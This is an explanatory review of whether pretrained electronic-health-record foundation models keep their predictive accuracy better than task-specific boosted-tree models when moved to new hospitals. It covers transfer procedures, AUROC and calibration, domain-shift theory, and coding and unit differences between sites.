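# Learned patient representations and task-specific clinical models moved to new hospitals without retraining

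## What is compared, and what "without retraining" can mean

Clinical prediction models use electronic health records to estimate how likely a patient is to have some outcome, such as dying during a hospital stay or being readmitted within thirty days of discharge. There are two main ways to build one. A task-specific model learns to predict a single outcome from labelled cases, meaning past patients whose outcome is known. A pretrained model learns from a very large number of unlabelled records to turn any patient's history into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the patient representation. Small classifiers for many different outcomes can then use the same representation. Researchers call these large pretrained models foundation models.

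Few hospitals can build their own pretrained model. Most lack the computing power (Wornow, Thapa and colleagues, 2023, *EHRSHOT*), and most researchers struggle to obtain records from more than a million patients (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024, *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*). The realistic plan is to build the model at one hospital, the source, and use it at another, the target. Accuracy usually falls because patients, coding habits and clinical practice differ between hospitals. Any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. The question is whether a pretrained model keeps more of its accuracy after the move than a task-specific one does. The answer depends heavily on which parts of the model are refitted at the target hospital, and papers describe that step vaguely and inconsistently.

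### One record, two kinds of model

A coded record is a list of events with timestamps. Each event carries a code from a standard dictionary, such as SNOMED for diagnoses, LOINC for laboratory tests or RxNorm for drugs. The record usually leaves out free-text notes and images. The 6,739 real Stanford patients whose data Wornow and colleagues released have an average of about 6,200 coded events each. The invented record below has eight events.

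| Time | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Jan 2025, 10:20 | Type 2 diabetes | diagnosis |
| 12 Jan 2025, 10:25 | Metformin (a diabetes drug) | drug |
| 3 Mar 2026, 14:10 | Inpatient admission | visit |
| 3 Mar 2026, 14:50 | Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL (a marker of kidney function) | laboratory result |
| 3 Mar 2026, 15:05 | Chest X-ray | procedure |
| 3 Mar 2026, 16:30 | Pneumonia | diagnosis |
| 3 Mar 2026, 17:00 | Ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) | drug |
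| 3 Mar 2026, 21:15 | Creatinine 2.4 mg/dL | laboratory result |

Suppose the hospital wants to predict, at midnight on the day of admission, whether this patient will stay for at least seven days. The model may use only events from before midnight. This rule is easy to break by accident, because coders finalise many diagnosis codes only after the patient has gone home. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, left such codes out for that reason. In this example, a doctor entered the pneumonia code on the day of admission.

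The usual task-specific model uses counts of the events in a patient's record. The patient gets a 2 for creatinine tests, a 1 for each of the other six events, and a 0 for each of the thousands of codes not in the record. Boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, use these counts to predict risk. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests (more than one creatinine test? any diabetes code?) and is trained to correct the errors of the earlier trees. The trees' combined outputs give a risk, say 0.31.

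Simple counting discards the order of events, their age and the values of tests, but some of this information can be recovered. *EHRSHOT* uses the hierarchy of the code dictionaries, so a pneumonia code also counts toward the broader categories above it. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) includes versions that keep separate counts for events from the last 30 days, 30 to 180 days ago, 180 to 365 days ago and earlier, and that split numeric results into tenths. In these versions, the diabetes diagnosis is counted in the oldest column and the two creatinine results in a column for high values. A count model can therefore be a fairly strong baseline, depending on how carefully it is built.

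A pretrained model handles the same eight events as a sequence. It first replaces each event with a token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and drops any event that the vocabulary lacks. To turn numbers into tokens, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, divided the values of each laboratory test into ten equally common ranges and gave each range its own token, so both creatinine results might become "creatinine, highest tenth". The encoder, the part that turns a record into a patient representation, then processes the tokens in order. In the models discussed here, it is a transformer, the network design behind large language models. At the last event before midnight, it outputs the patient representation, for example 768 numbers, none of which has a plain clinical meaning on its own.

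A head turns that list into a risk. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₇₆₈r₇₆₈))

The r's are the patient representation. The head learns the w's and b, 769 numbers in all, from labelled cases. To predict readmission as well, the hospital keeps the encoder and fits another 769 numbers. With boosted trees, it would have to train a new model on the counts.

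### How an encoder learns from unlabelled records

The encoder most often used in transfer experiments is CLMBR-T-base, which the Shah lab at Stanford University trained and released for research. It learned by next-event prediction. In the invented record, for example, the model receives the events up to and including the chest X-ray and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the next event. The actual next event is the pneumonia diagnosis. If the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is −ln 0.02, about 3.9; if the probability had been 0.20, the loss would have been about 1.6. The training procedure then adjusts all the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, moves on one event, and repeats this across every record.

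Pretraining needs no manual labels, because the next event in each record is the correct answer. The model improves by learning which tests tend to follow which complaints and which drugs follow which diagnoses. Researchers hope that enough of these patterns hold at other hospitals for the representation to transfer. After pretraining, the part of the model that outputs next-event probabilities is no longer needed, and the internal state it used to compute them serves as the patient representation.

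CLMBR-T-base has 141 million parameters in 12 transformer layers. It was trained on records from 2.57 million patients who received care at Stanford's adult and children's hospitals between 2008 and 2022. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* estimates that these records contain about 1.8 billion events. Pretraining took roughly four days on a single graphics processor, according to *EHRSHOT*, so the records were far scarcer than the computing time.

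A model moved to a new hospital without retraining keeps its original vocabulary. The vocabulary of the Shah lab's *CLMBR-T-Base* consists, according to the model card, of the 65,536 codes that occurred most often in the Stanford data, drawn from 21 sources. (Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), who took the model to an Italian hospital, give 26,249 tokens in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, but the card's breakdown by source adds up to 65,536.) Of the 65,536 codes, 396 are Stanford's private codes for its own care sites, which can never occur anywhere else. The lab also cautions on the card that the model reflects how Stanford delivers care and may not generalise well to other hospitals.

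### Four degrees of transfer

A model with an encoder and a head can be used at a new hospital in several ways. For each one, the table shows what happens to the encoder and the head and what the target hospital has to contribute.

| Degree of transfer | Encoder | Head | Target hospital contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved unchanged | from the source | from the source | records in the right format |
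| Locally fitted head | from the source, frozen | fitted at the target | labelled cases |
| Continued pretraining | from the source, then trained further at the target | fitted at the target | unlabelled records, computing, labelled cases |
| Local model | none, or trained at the target from the start | fitted at the target | all the training data |

A task-specific model has no encoder to freeze, so a new hospital using boosted trees normally either takes the whole model unchanged or trains its own.

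The 2025 study by Burkhart and colleagues is a clear example of moving a model unchanged. They trained an encoder on MIMIC-IV, a public research database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, fitted logistic regression heads on the same patients, and ran both parts unchanged on patients at the University of Chicago. Strictly, "unchanged" also covers data preparation. In their 2026 study, Burkhart and colleagues learned the vocabulary and the cut-points for the tenths from Boston patients and applied them at every hospital, so "highest tenth" in Chicago means the highest tenth by Boston's standards. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) kept the Boston scaling of the input variables when they moved their intensive-care model without retraining, and recomputed the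 scaling at each target hospital when they retrained.

With a locally fitted head, the encoder stays frozen and the target hospital fits the small classifier on its own patients. Guo and colleagues did this in 2024 with CLMBR-T-base at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and on the Boston data, using 70 per cent of each hospital's cohort to fit the heads. Fitting 769 numbers takes little computing, but enough labels may be hard to get. The 37,960 SickKids admissions in that study included 216 deaths, which leaves about 150 for fitting a head that predicts death. A hospital that has just changed its record system, or that wants to predict something rarer, may have to wait years for as many.

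A local head also changes what the experiment tests. A model moved unchanged works only if the patient representation still contains the useful information at the new hospital and encodes it in the same way, because the head's weights are fixed. With a local head, the representation only has to contain the information in a form the new head can learn to use. This is an easier test, so good results with a local head do not imply that the whole model would have worked unchanged.

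Continued pretraining resumes next-event prediction on the target hospital's own unlabelled records. Guo and colleagues ran it for up to 10 million steps and stopped when the loss on held-out local patients no longer improved. They then fitted local heads as before, so this approach also needs labels. It does not enlarge the vocabulary, so a Toronto code missing from Stanford's list stays missing. The most local option is a model trained entirely at the target hospital, either boosted trees on local counts or, for the few hospitals with enough records, a model pretrained from scratch. Guo and colleagues built both kinds, training the SickKids encoder on up to 1.6 million patients.

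Some procedures fall between these degrees. Supervised fine-tuning uses labelled cases to adjust the encoder as well as the head. The 2025 Chicago study went on to do this with its Boston models, using 5 per cent of the Chicago data. Pardo and colleagues tried retraining only the final layers of their network and, separately, only the layer that handles the time series.

Authors use "without retraining" both for a model moved unchanged and for a frozen encoder with a locally fitted head. Pardo and colleagues mean that nothing changed. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) report that *PORTER*, a pretrained model that represents events by their written descriptions, transferred "without retraining or vocabulary mapping" to event names that were not in its pretraining data. The encoder stayed fixed, but for every task they trained a logistic regression head on labelled admissions described with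 the new names. They followed the same protocol when they moved the model from Toronto to Boston. "Zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Pardo and colleagues use it to mean moving the model unchanged. Nicora and colleagues, writing a month later, apply it to the patient representations that CLMBR-T-base computed for Italian patients, and then train new predictors on 80 per cent of the local data. A hospital with no labelled cases could therefore use only the procedure of Pardo and colleagues.

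### AUROC, calibration and the transfer penalty

Most of these studies report accuracy as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might predict risks of 0.31 and 0.12 for two patients who stayed at least a week, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for three who went home earlier. Of the six pairs of one long-stay and one short-stay patient, the model orders five correctly and one incorrectly (0.12 is below 0.20), so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

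The AUROC in that calculation depends only on the order of the risks. Halving all five risks leaves it at 0.83, although the risks are now badly off. The change harms calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about ten in a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent have the outcome. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues computed it in 2024 by sorting patients into ten equally large groups by predicted risk, taking the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps. With two groups, one predicted at 4 per cent and observed at 2, the other predicted at 30 and observed at 20, the ECE is 0.06. For rare outcomes, a low ECE is weak evidence that a model is good. If 0.6 per cent of patients die, a model that gives everyone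 a risk of 0.6 per cent has an ECE close to zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

A model's calibration is easily lost when it moves to a new hospital, because outcomes are more common at some hospitals than at others. In the 2024 cohorts, 27.7 per cent of the Boston patients and 16.1 per cent of the Toronto patients stayed a week or longer. A Boston model moved unchanged to Toronto would tend to predict too many long stays even if it ranked the patients perfectly. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population*, a study of patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter, describes a simple way to recalibrate a model by fitting a logistic regression with the model's own prediction as its only input. This estimates only two numbers, an intercept and a slope. It doesn't change the AUROC as long as the slope is positive, but it needs labelled cases from the target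 hospital to correct for conditions there.

The transfer penalty is a model's accuracy at the source hospital minus its accuracy at the target. With a single source and a single target, this difference mixes the loss caused by the move with how hard each hospital's patients are to predict. Suppose a model scores 0.80 at the source and 0.75 at the target, where the best local model reaches only 0.76. The penalty is 0.05, but the move accounts for only about 0.01 of it. Burkhart and colleagues avoid much of this problem in the 2026 study by testing models from each of three hospitals at all three. They average the three results from models tested at their source hospital and subtract the average of the six results from models tested elsewhere. Each hospital has the same weight as a test site in both averages, so a hospital with hard-to-predict patients lowers both equally.

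### When a smaller loss is not the better result

Even a well-measured penalty can mislead, because "more robust" can mean either a smaller drop in performance or better performance at the new hospital. Suppose a pretrained model scores 0.84 at the source hospital and 0.77 at the target, while boosted trees score 0.80 and 0.75. The trees lose less (0.05 against 0.07), but the pretrained model is still better by 0.02 at the target hospital, where it would be used. Judged by the penalty alone, even a model that guesses at random would look robust, because it scores 0.5 at both hospitals.

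The same ambiguity arises in research on image classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) distinguishes relative robustness from effective robustness. Relative robustness is the gain in accuracy on the shifted data that a method brings. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds what a baseline trend predicts from its accuracy on the ordinary data. A useful method should have both. Hospital studies rarely compare enough models to establish a convincing baseline trend, so it is more practical to report accuracy at both the source and the target and judge the models by the target figure, using the penalty as a clue to why they differ.

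Two comparisons are fair. The first moves both models unchanged, the encoder with its head and the complete set of boosted trees, and suits a hospital that has no labelled cases. The second compares a moved encoder that has a locally fitted head with a local task-specific model, using the same labelled cases for both. It suits a hospital that has labels and wants to know whether an encoder trained elsewhere predicts better with them than boosted trees would.

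It is easy to make an unfair comparison by accident. If the encoder gets a local head and the trees arrive unchanged from the source hospital, only the first model has learned from the target's labelled cases, and any gap between them partly reflects the value of those labels. It is unclear whether this happened in the 2026 exchange among three hospitals. Burkhart and colleagues write that they learned the heads "on the training subset of each dataset", which could mean that each head was fitted at the source hospital and moved with its encoder, or that every hospital fitted its own heads on whatever encoder it received. In the first case, the study compares two models moved unchanged, but in the second, the encoder's head was fitted locally and only the trees moved unchanged.

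## The theoretical argument for robustness, and its limits

The first reason to expect a pretrained model to hold up better than boosted trees at a new hospital is that it learns from more data. Almost any patient record can be used to train next-event prediction, whereas a labelled case must be the right kind of admission with a known outcome. CLMBR-T-base learned from 2.57 million Stanford patients. A team that trains boosted trees to predict death at SickKids has about 150 deaths to learn from. With so few, some of the patterns the trees find will reflect chance features of those patients or how the hospital worked in those years, and it is hard to tell from the data which patterns will hold elsewhere.

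The training task should also make learned representations more robust. A model trained to predict one outcome can do well by using any feature that accompanies it at the source hospital, even if the reason is specific to that hospital. A model trained to predict every next event, across thousands of codes, gains most from patterns that recur in many kinds of patients. For example, failing kidneys raise creatinine, and metformin tends to follow a diabetes diagnosis. Such patterns come from physiology and widely shared guidelines, so they should hold in Toronto as well as in California.

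The rest of the argument is that the head, a logistic regression with 769 parameters, is less able to fit patterns specific to one hospital than hundreds of trees grown over thousands of code counts. But a small head helps only if those patterns are not already in the patient representation. If one of the representation's 768 numbers happens to track which ward admitted the patient, the regression can give it a large weight as easily as a tree can split on it.

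The claim that learned patient representations are robust spread faster than the evidence for it. Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models*, reviewed 84 pretrained models for medical records, 34 of which produced patient representations. They wrote that classifiers built on such representations tend to be more accurate and more robust than traditional ones, but they did not include robustness among the six benefits for which they then checked the evidence. There was evidence of better accuracy for almost all of the 34 models and of needing fewer labels for a good number, but little evidence for the other four benefits.

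### What can change between hospitals

Call the record X and the outcome Y, with Y = 1 for a patient who dies and Y = 0 for one who survives. A hospital's data follow a joint distribution that factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, the new hospital may have older patients, but patients with the same record have the same risk at both hospitals. Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, fewer patients may die at the new hospital, but the records of those who die, and of those who survive, are distributed as before. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses these definitions, but the terms are not settled. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) holds P(Y | X) fixed under label shift, which makes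 label shift a special case of covariate shift.

Under the first definition, label shift does alter P(Y | X), but simple arithmetic can correct for it. It is harder to correct for a change in the relation between record and outcome that differences in frequency don't explain, where the same record means different things at the source and target hospitals. Moving a model between real hospitals involves a mix of all these shifts.

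### A bound on the error at the new hospital

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a move. For a classifier h that answers yes or no,

error at target ≤ error at source + ½d + λ

The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. The divergence d measures how much the two hospitals' patients differ, based on how often classifiers in the family disagree about them. Each pair of classifiers has a disagreement rate at the source and one at the target, and d is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs.

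Let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. At the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement at the target exceeds their disagreement at the source by at most ½d. At the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. If h has a 5 per cent error at the source, ½d is 3 percentage points and λ is 4 per cent, then the error at the target is at most 12 per cent.

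A hospital can estimate a divergence of this kind without any labels by training a classifier to tell source patients from target patients. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the divergence is 0. If it makes no mistakes, the divergence is 2, and the bound allows an error of 100 per cent. A classifier that mislabels a fifth of each group gives a divergence of 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, which raises the bound on error by half that amount, 0.6.

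With a pretrained model, the family consists of all possible heads on the representation. To tighten the bound, an encoder would have to make patients from the two hospitals hard to tell apart while keeping enough information for one head to work well at both. These aims conflict. An encoder that gave every patient the same 768 numbers would bring d to zero, but λ would then be the error of making the same prediction for everyone. Next-event training at the source doesn't directly optimize for either aim, because it uses no target records, so any tightening is a by-product. The bound can't tighten much when the populations are very different. In the cohorts of Guo and colleagues, for example, the median age is 56 in Boston and 7 in Toronto, so a representation that preserves age also reveals the hospital.

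The bound is more useful for identifying what affects error at a new hospital than for calculating that error. Estimating d from samples adds a term that grows with the flexibility of the head and shrinks with the number of patients. For a head with 769 parameters and 40,000 unlabelled patients per hospital, that term alone is about 2.6 at 95 per cent confidence, which makes the bound uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. For rare outcomes, λ can be small even if no useful model transfers. A classifier that predicts that nobody will die is wrong for 3.6 per cent of the Boston patients and 0.6 per cent of the Toronto patients, so λ for in-hospital death is at most 0.042. The bound applies to yes-or-no errors, and for rare outcomes it hardly constrains the AUROC.

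The theory does explain why a few local labels change so much. Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture of source and target errors, with weight α on the target. The penalty for the difference between hospitals is then at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), which is zero when α = 1, as it is for a locally fitted head. Performance then depends on whether the hospital has enough labelled cases and whether the representation has kept the information needed for the task.

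### When only the outcome frequency changes

In the 2024 cohorts, 3.6 per cent of the Boston patients died in hospital (1,599 of 44,055), against 0.6 per cent in Toronto. Suppose, unrealistically, that nothing else differed. Bayes' rule splits the odds of death into two factors:

odds given the record = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

Under pure label shift, the first factor does not change. The second falls from 0.036/0.964 (about 0.037) to 0.006/0.994 (about 0.006), a factor of 0.16. A Boston prediction of 10 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.111, which multiplied by 0.16 gives 0.018, a risk of about 1.8 per cent (1.7 with the unrounded counts). A Boston model moved unchanged would therefore overstate this patient's risk more than fivefold. Readmission within thirty days is more common in Toronto (6.0 per cent) than in Boston (0.6 per cent), so for that outcome a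 Boston prediction of 10 per cent should become more than 50 per cent.

An encoder alone cannot make this correction, because it computes the representation only from the patient's record. Two patients with identical records, one in each city, would need predicted risks of 10 and 1.8 per cent because their hospitals' death rates differ, and neither record contains that rate. The correction belongs in the head, and is made by adding ln 0.16, about −1.8, to the intercept b. It needs only the overall death rate, which a hospital can count without assembling a labelled training set.

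If P(X | Y) is fixed, patients who die and patients who survive have the same feature distributions as at the original hospital, so the AUROC would not change. A study that reported only AUROC would therefore find no loss of performance from the transfer, even for a model whose predicted risks were five times too high.

In practice, when the frequency of a disease differs between hospitals, other things usually differ too. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that places differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes, such as diet, genes and exposure to drugs. A condition may also have subtypes, some easier to predict than others. A model can then have a higher AUROC at a hospital with more of the easy subtype than at the hospital where it was developed, and adjusting the intercept would correct only part of the change.

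### Next-event training also rewards local routine

The argument that next-event prediction teaches general medicine leaves out that a code enters the record because someone ordered a test, gave a drug or wrote down a diagnosis. In the invented record, the staff check the patient's creatinine twice on the day of admission. Predicting the second test takes some knowledge of kidneys and some knowledge of when this hospital repeats its blood tests. Either kind of knowledge lowers the training loss in the same way.

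In *EHR2Path*, for example, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Boston records to generate the next hour of a patient's hospital record, including vital signs, laboratory results and bedside charting. The correct answer contains only what staff recorded in that hour, so the model has to predict which measurements the nurses will take as well as the results. Which measurements they take depends on Boston's routines.

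Such routines carry information about patients. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. They order tests at other times disproportionately for patients whose condition worries them. The hour at which a clinician orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. An encoder that learns this pattern will improve predictions at the source hospital, but the same hour may not be informative at a hospital with a different timetable. Researchers made a similar mistake when they attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

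Lasko and colleagues expect models trained without labels to fail between sites for the same reasons as models trained with them. What staff measure, and how and when they measure it, depends on the site, and a powerful enough model can infer the site from the record and use it. Nicora and colleagues likewise note that a pretrained record model reflects the disease mix, guidelines and treatment pathways of its source. More data and a larger encoder don't obviously help, because they also make it easier to learn a site's routines.

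Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two. A process model, trained separately at each hospital, would turn local records into estimates of the patient's underlying condition, and a disease model, shared by all hospitals, would predict outcomes from those estimates. Their best example is a system that de Fauw and colleagues built to make specialist referral decisions from eye scans. Its error rate was 5.5 per cent on the type of scanner it was trained on and 46 per cent on another. Retraining only the part that converts raw scans into maps of tissue layers reduced the error on the new scanner to 3 per cent.

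The usual arrangement, a frozen encoder with a locally fitted head, does the reverse. It keeps the part that reads the raw record and refits the part that predicts the outcome, which is the wrong part to refit if local recording habits are the main obstacle. The eye-scan team had an advantage because experts could label tissue layers by hand. Nobody has an equally clear list of the intermediate features that connect a hospital record to a patient's condition, and Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of their proposal.

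### Pretraining helps with extrapolation, not with bias

Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked which failures pretraining can prevent, and began with a small theorem about logistic regression. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, either random or pretrained, and each step adds multiples of the training inputs to them. Suppose that no labelled patient has ever received a certain drug. The count for that drug is zero in every case, so its weight never moves from where it started. In general the final weights are the sum of two parts:

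final weights = (part fixed by the labelled data) + (initial weights in directions the labelled data never cover)

Pretraining determines how a model handles inputs unlike anything in the labelled data. Where the labelled data do cover the inputs, those data determine the weights, so the model also learns any bias in them. If night-time tests are associated with death among the labelled cases, the model will learn that association whatever its initial weights.

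The team then tested the idea on image classifiers, measuring effective robustness against a baseline of models trained from scratch. They built four shifts from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Pretrained models gained substantially on the two shifts that introduced something new, an unfamiliar colour tint and upside-down pictures. They gained almost nothing on the other two, which introduced nothing new. In one, a tint that had correlated with the correct label during training no longer did; in the other, only the class frequencies changed. Gains were also small on natural data, even for large models. The largest of the 55 pretrained models had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion captioned images, but the highest effective robustness any of the 55 reached on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles the original, was 1.8 per cent.

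The result for class frequencies is the experimental counterpart of the Boston and Toronto calculation. For other shifts, much depends on whether the pretraining data cover what is new at the hospital. Stanford's pretraining data include children, so a head fitted only on adult inpatients might extrapolate to younger patients better than trees trained on the same adults. Tests across age groups bear on this. But the image models had learned from pictures collected far outside the labelled set. An encoder pretrained at one hospital has learned from many more patients than the labelled set contains, but not from other hospitals' practices, so the case for extrapolation is weaker than it is for images.

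These results may not carry over fully to hospital studies. The theorem covers a linear model, and the experiments fine-tuned the whole network on labelled data, whereas most hospital studies freeze the encoder. Freezing preserves what the encoder learned in pretraining, including anything it learned about local routine.

Later work mostly supports the distinction. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) combined several shifts at once and found that pretraining raised scores a great deal. With pretrained weights instead of training from scratch, one method's average score rose from 64 to 82 on controlled datasets and from 54 to 68 on real-world ones. These gains are in raw performance, which can improve without any effective robustness. A feature that predicts the answer only in the training data remained the hardest problem, harder than some combinations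 of other shifts. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for models that learn from images and captions together.

More hopefully, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a little carefully chosen data can remove a bias that pretraining leaves in place. In a collection of celebrity photographs, 24 per cent of the women and 2 per cent of the men were blond, so models used gender to predict hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the whole collection barely helped. Fine-tuning it on 64 images, half of them copies edited to change only the hair colour, made it both accurate and robust. Nobody can make a copy of a patient that differs in only one characteristic, but the result suggests that the composition of a local labelled set may matter as much as its size.

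### Confounding by provenance

Pooling records from several hospitals to reduce the effect of local quirks can introduce a new problem, confounding by provenance, when a record's source is associated with the outcome being predicted. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) examines notes that mention drug abuse. Of 2,528 notes from the University of Washington, 41.1 per cent were positive, against 19.8 per cent of 1,877 notes from the Boston intensive-care database MIMIC-III. The gap probably reflects how the annotators selected notes rather than how common drug abuse was, but a model trained on the pooled notes can still use it to improve its predictions by recognising where a note came from.

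Tan and colleagues express the effect as a weighted average. For a note whose text says nothing about drugs,

P(drug abuse | style) = sum over sources of P(drug abuse | source) × P(source | style)

If local abbreviations make a note 90 per cent likely to be from Washington, its predicted risk is 0.9 × 41.1 + 0.1 × 19.8, or 39 per cent. A note that is 90 per cent likely to be from Boston gets 22 per cent. The first prediction becomes wrong once Washington starts collecting notes at random. A better encoder does not in itself prevent this error, since it may recognise a note's source more reliably.

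In a companion study, *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether pretrained text representations resist this. They froze two language models, Sentence-BERT and Llama 2, fitted logistic regression heads, and changed how the positive notes were divided between the two sources at test time. They measured how steeply accuracy changed with the shift, so a slope of zero would mean complete robustness. With 72 per cent of notes positive overall, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was slightly more robust (slope 0.013) than a simple list of the words present (0.016), and Sentence-BERT was clearly less robust (0.028). The pretrained models were more accurate on one of the two datasets, so they could still be the better choice there.

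Ding and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving the regression the source as an extra input during training, then averaging its predictions over both sources at test time, a method they call backdoor adjustment. In one setting this cut the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005. However, in the Washington and Boston experiments, the adjusted models did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the shift favoured the shortcut.

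Tan and colleagues extended these tests to eighteen training methods. In training, positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test reversed the ratio while keeping the overall frequencies fixed. The test notes came from the same two sources, so the experiment simulates a change at a known hospital and gives only indirect evidence about new hospitals. They scored each method by its accuracy in the subgroup where it did worst. In predicting death from MIMIC-III notes, ordinary training reached 0.37, and most methods designed to learn features that hold across sources scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Discarding notes until both sources had the same share of positive cases reached 0.47, and it also beat ordinary training on drug abuse (0.87 against 0.83) and hate speech (0.61 against 0.51). This method needs labelled cases from every source, and it removes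 only the differences in frequency that the team knows to look for.

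## How hospitals differ in coding, recording and practice

Mapping can usually correct differences between hospitals that are visible in a single entry. Other differences appear only across thousands of records, or come from decisions that nobody writes down. All of them change the input to a model moved to a new hospital, and a few also change the meaning of the outcome it predicts.

### One potassium result at two hospitals

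Suppose hospital B wants to use a model trained at hospital A, and each hospital has just admitted a patient with a blood potassium of 5.8, which is above the normal range and can disturb the heart's rhythm. A doctor would treat the two results alike, but the model may not, depending on how each hospital prepares its data.

Each laboratory system files results under local codes, which someone has to map to a shared dictionary such as LOINC. LOINC has one code for potassium in serum or plasma (2823-3) and another for potassium in whole blood (6298-4), which blood-gas machines measure. Lasko and colleagues point out that hospitals that both use LOINC may choose different codes for clinically equivalent tests. If most potassium results carry the first code at hospital A and the second at hospital B, boosted trees trained at A will have a potassium column that counts only the first code, and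 it will be zero for most of B's patients. The software raises no error because zero is a valid count.

Hospitals also record results in different units. Burkhart and colleagues give potassium in milliequivalents per litre, and Guo and colleagues give it in millimoles per litre. The number is the same in both units because the potassium ion carries a single charge. The number for haemoglobin, however, is ten times larger in g/L than in g/dL. The same two studies define anaemia as a haemoglobin below 7.0 g/dL and below 70 g/L, which are the same concentration. If hospital B sends a value of 68 g/L to a model that expects g/dL, the model places a patient who may need a transfusion in the highest tenth of haemoglobin values.

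Missing information about units can prevent researchers from testing whether a model transfers. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) used records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York and converted each laboratory test to its most common unit where they could. For the 5.3 per cent of results that had no unit, they kept the event and marked the value as missing. They could not test how well MOTOR, a pretrained model with public weights, transfers to Columbia because they knew too little about the units in its training data.

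The value then goes into one of ten ranges. Suppose the highest tenth of potassium results starts at 5.2 at hospital A and at 6.0 at hospital B, which runs a large dialysis unit. A result of 5.8 falls in the highest tenth by A's cut-offs but in the second-highest by B's. Which cut-offs are better depends on why B's results run higher. If B's patients have worse kidneys, A's cut-offs are better, because 5.8 is equally dangerous at both hospitals. If red blood cells break open on the way to B's laboratory and leak potassium, B's own cut-offs would undo some of the distortion.

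Burkhart and colleagues divided each measurement and dose into ten ranges, with cut-offs set on data from Boston. The share of values in each range varied much less across their three hospitals for some measurements and doses than for others. For the painkiller fentanyl, two of the ten ranges are empty because several of the Boston cut-offs coincide, which happens when a large share of doses are the same size. At a hospital with a different standard dose, most doses would fall into a single range determined by Boston's dosing.

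In the last step, CLMBR-T-base drops the event if its token isn't in the vocabulary. Potassium is such a common test that any vocabulary will include it in some form. But the vocabulary may not include a rarer code for the same test, or codes for many of the new hospital's drugs and procedures.

### Which events reach the model

Nicora and colleagues had to map the records of a hospital in Pavia, whose database holds hundreds of thousands of distinct concepts, to the vocabulary of CLMBR-T-base. Where the vocabulary lacked an Italian code, their program searched the dictionary's hierarchy for an equivalent code or a broader parent code up to three levels up. It found a match for 98 per cent of diagnosis codes, 75 per cent of procedure codes, 69 per cent of laboratory codes and 36 per cent of drug codes. They suspect that drug codes matched least often because drug dictionaries are so detailed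 and because European and American products differ.

These percentages are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a code counts as covered even if it was matched only to a parent code, so pneumococcal pneumonia can become plain pneumonia. Second, the percentages count codes rather than events, and some codes are used far more often than others. In Pavia, 21 codes made up half of all laboratory results. With 69 per cent of codes covered, the model could have received nearly every result or missed a great many, depending on whether those 21 were matched. After the mapping, 4,017 distinct tokens remained to describe the Italian patients, about 6 per cent of the Stanford vocabulary.

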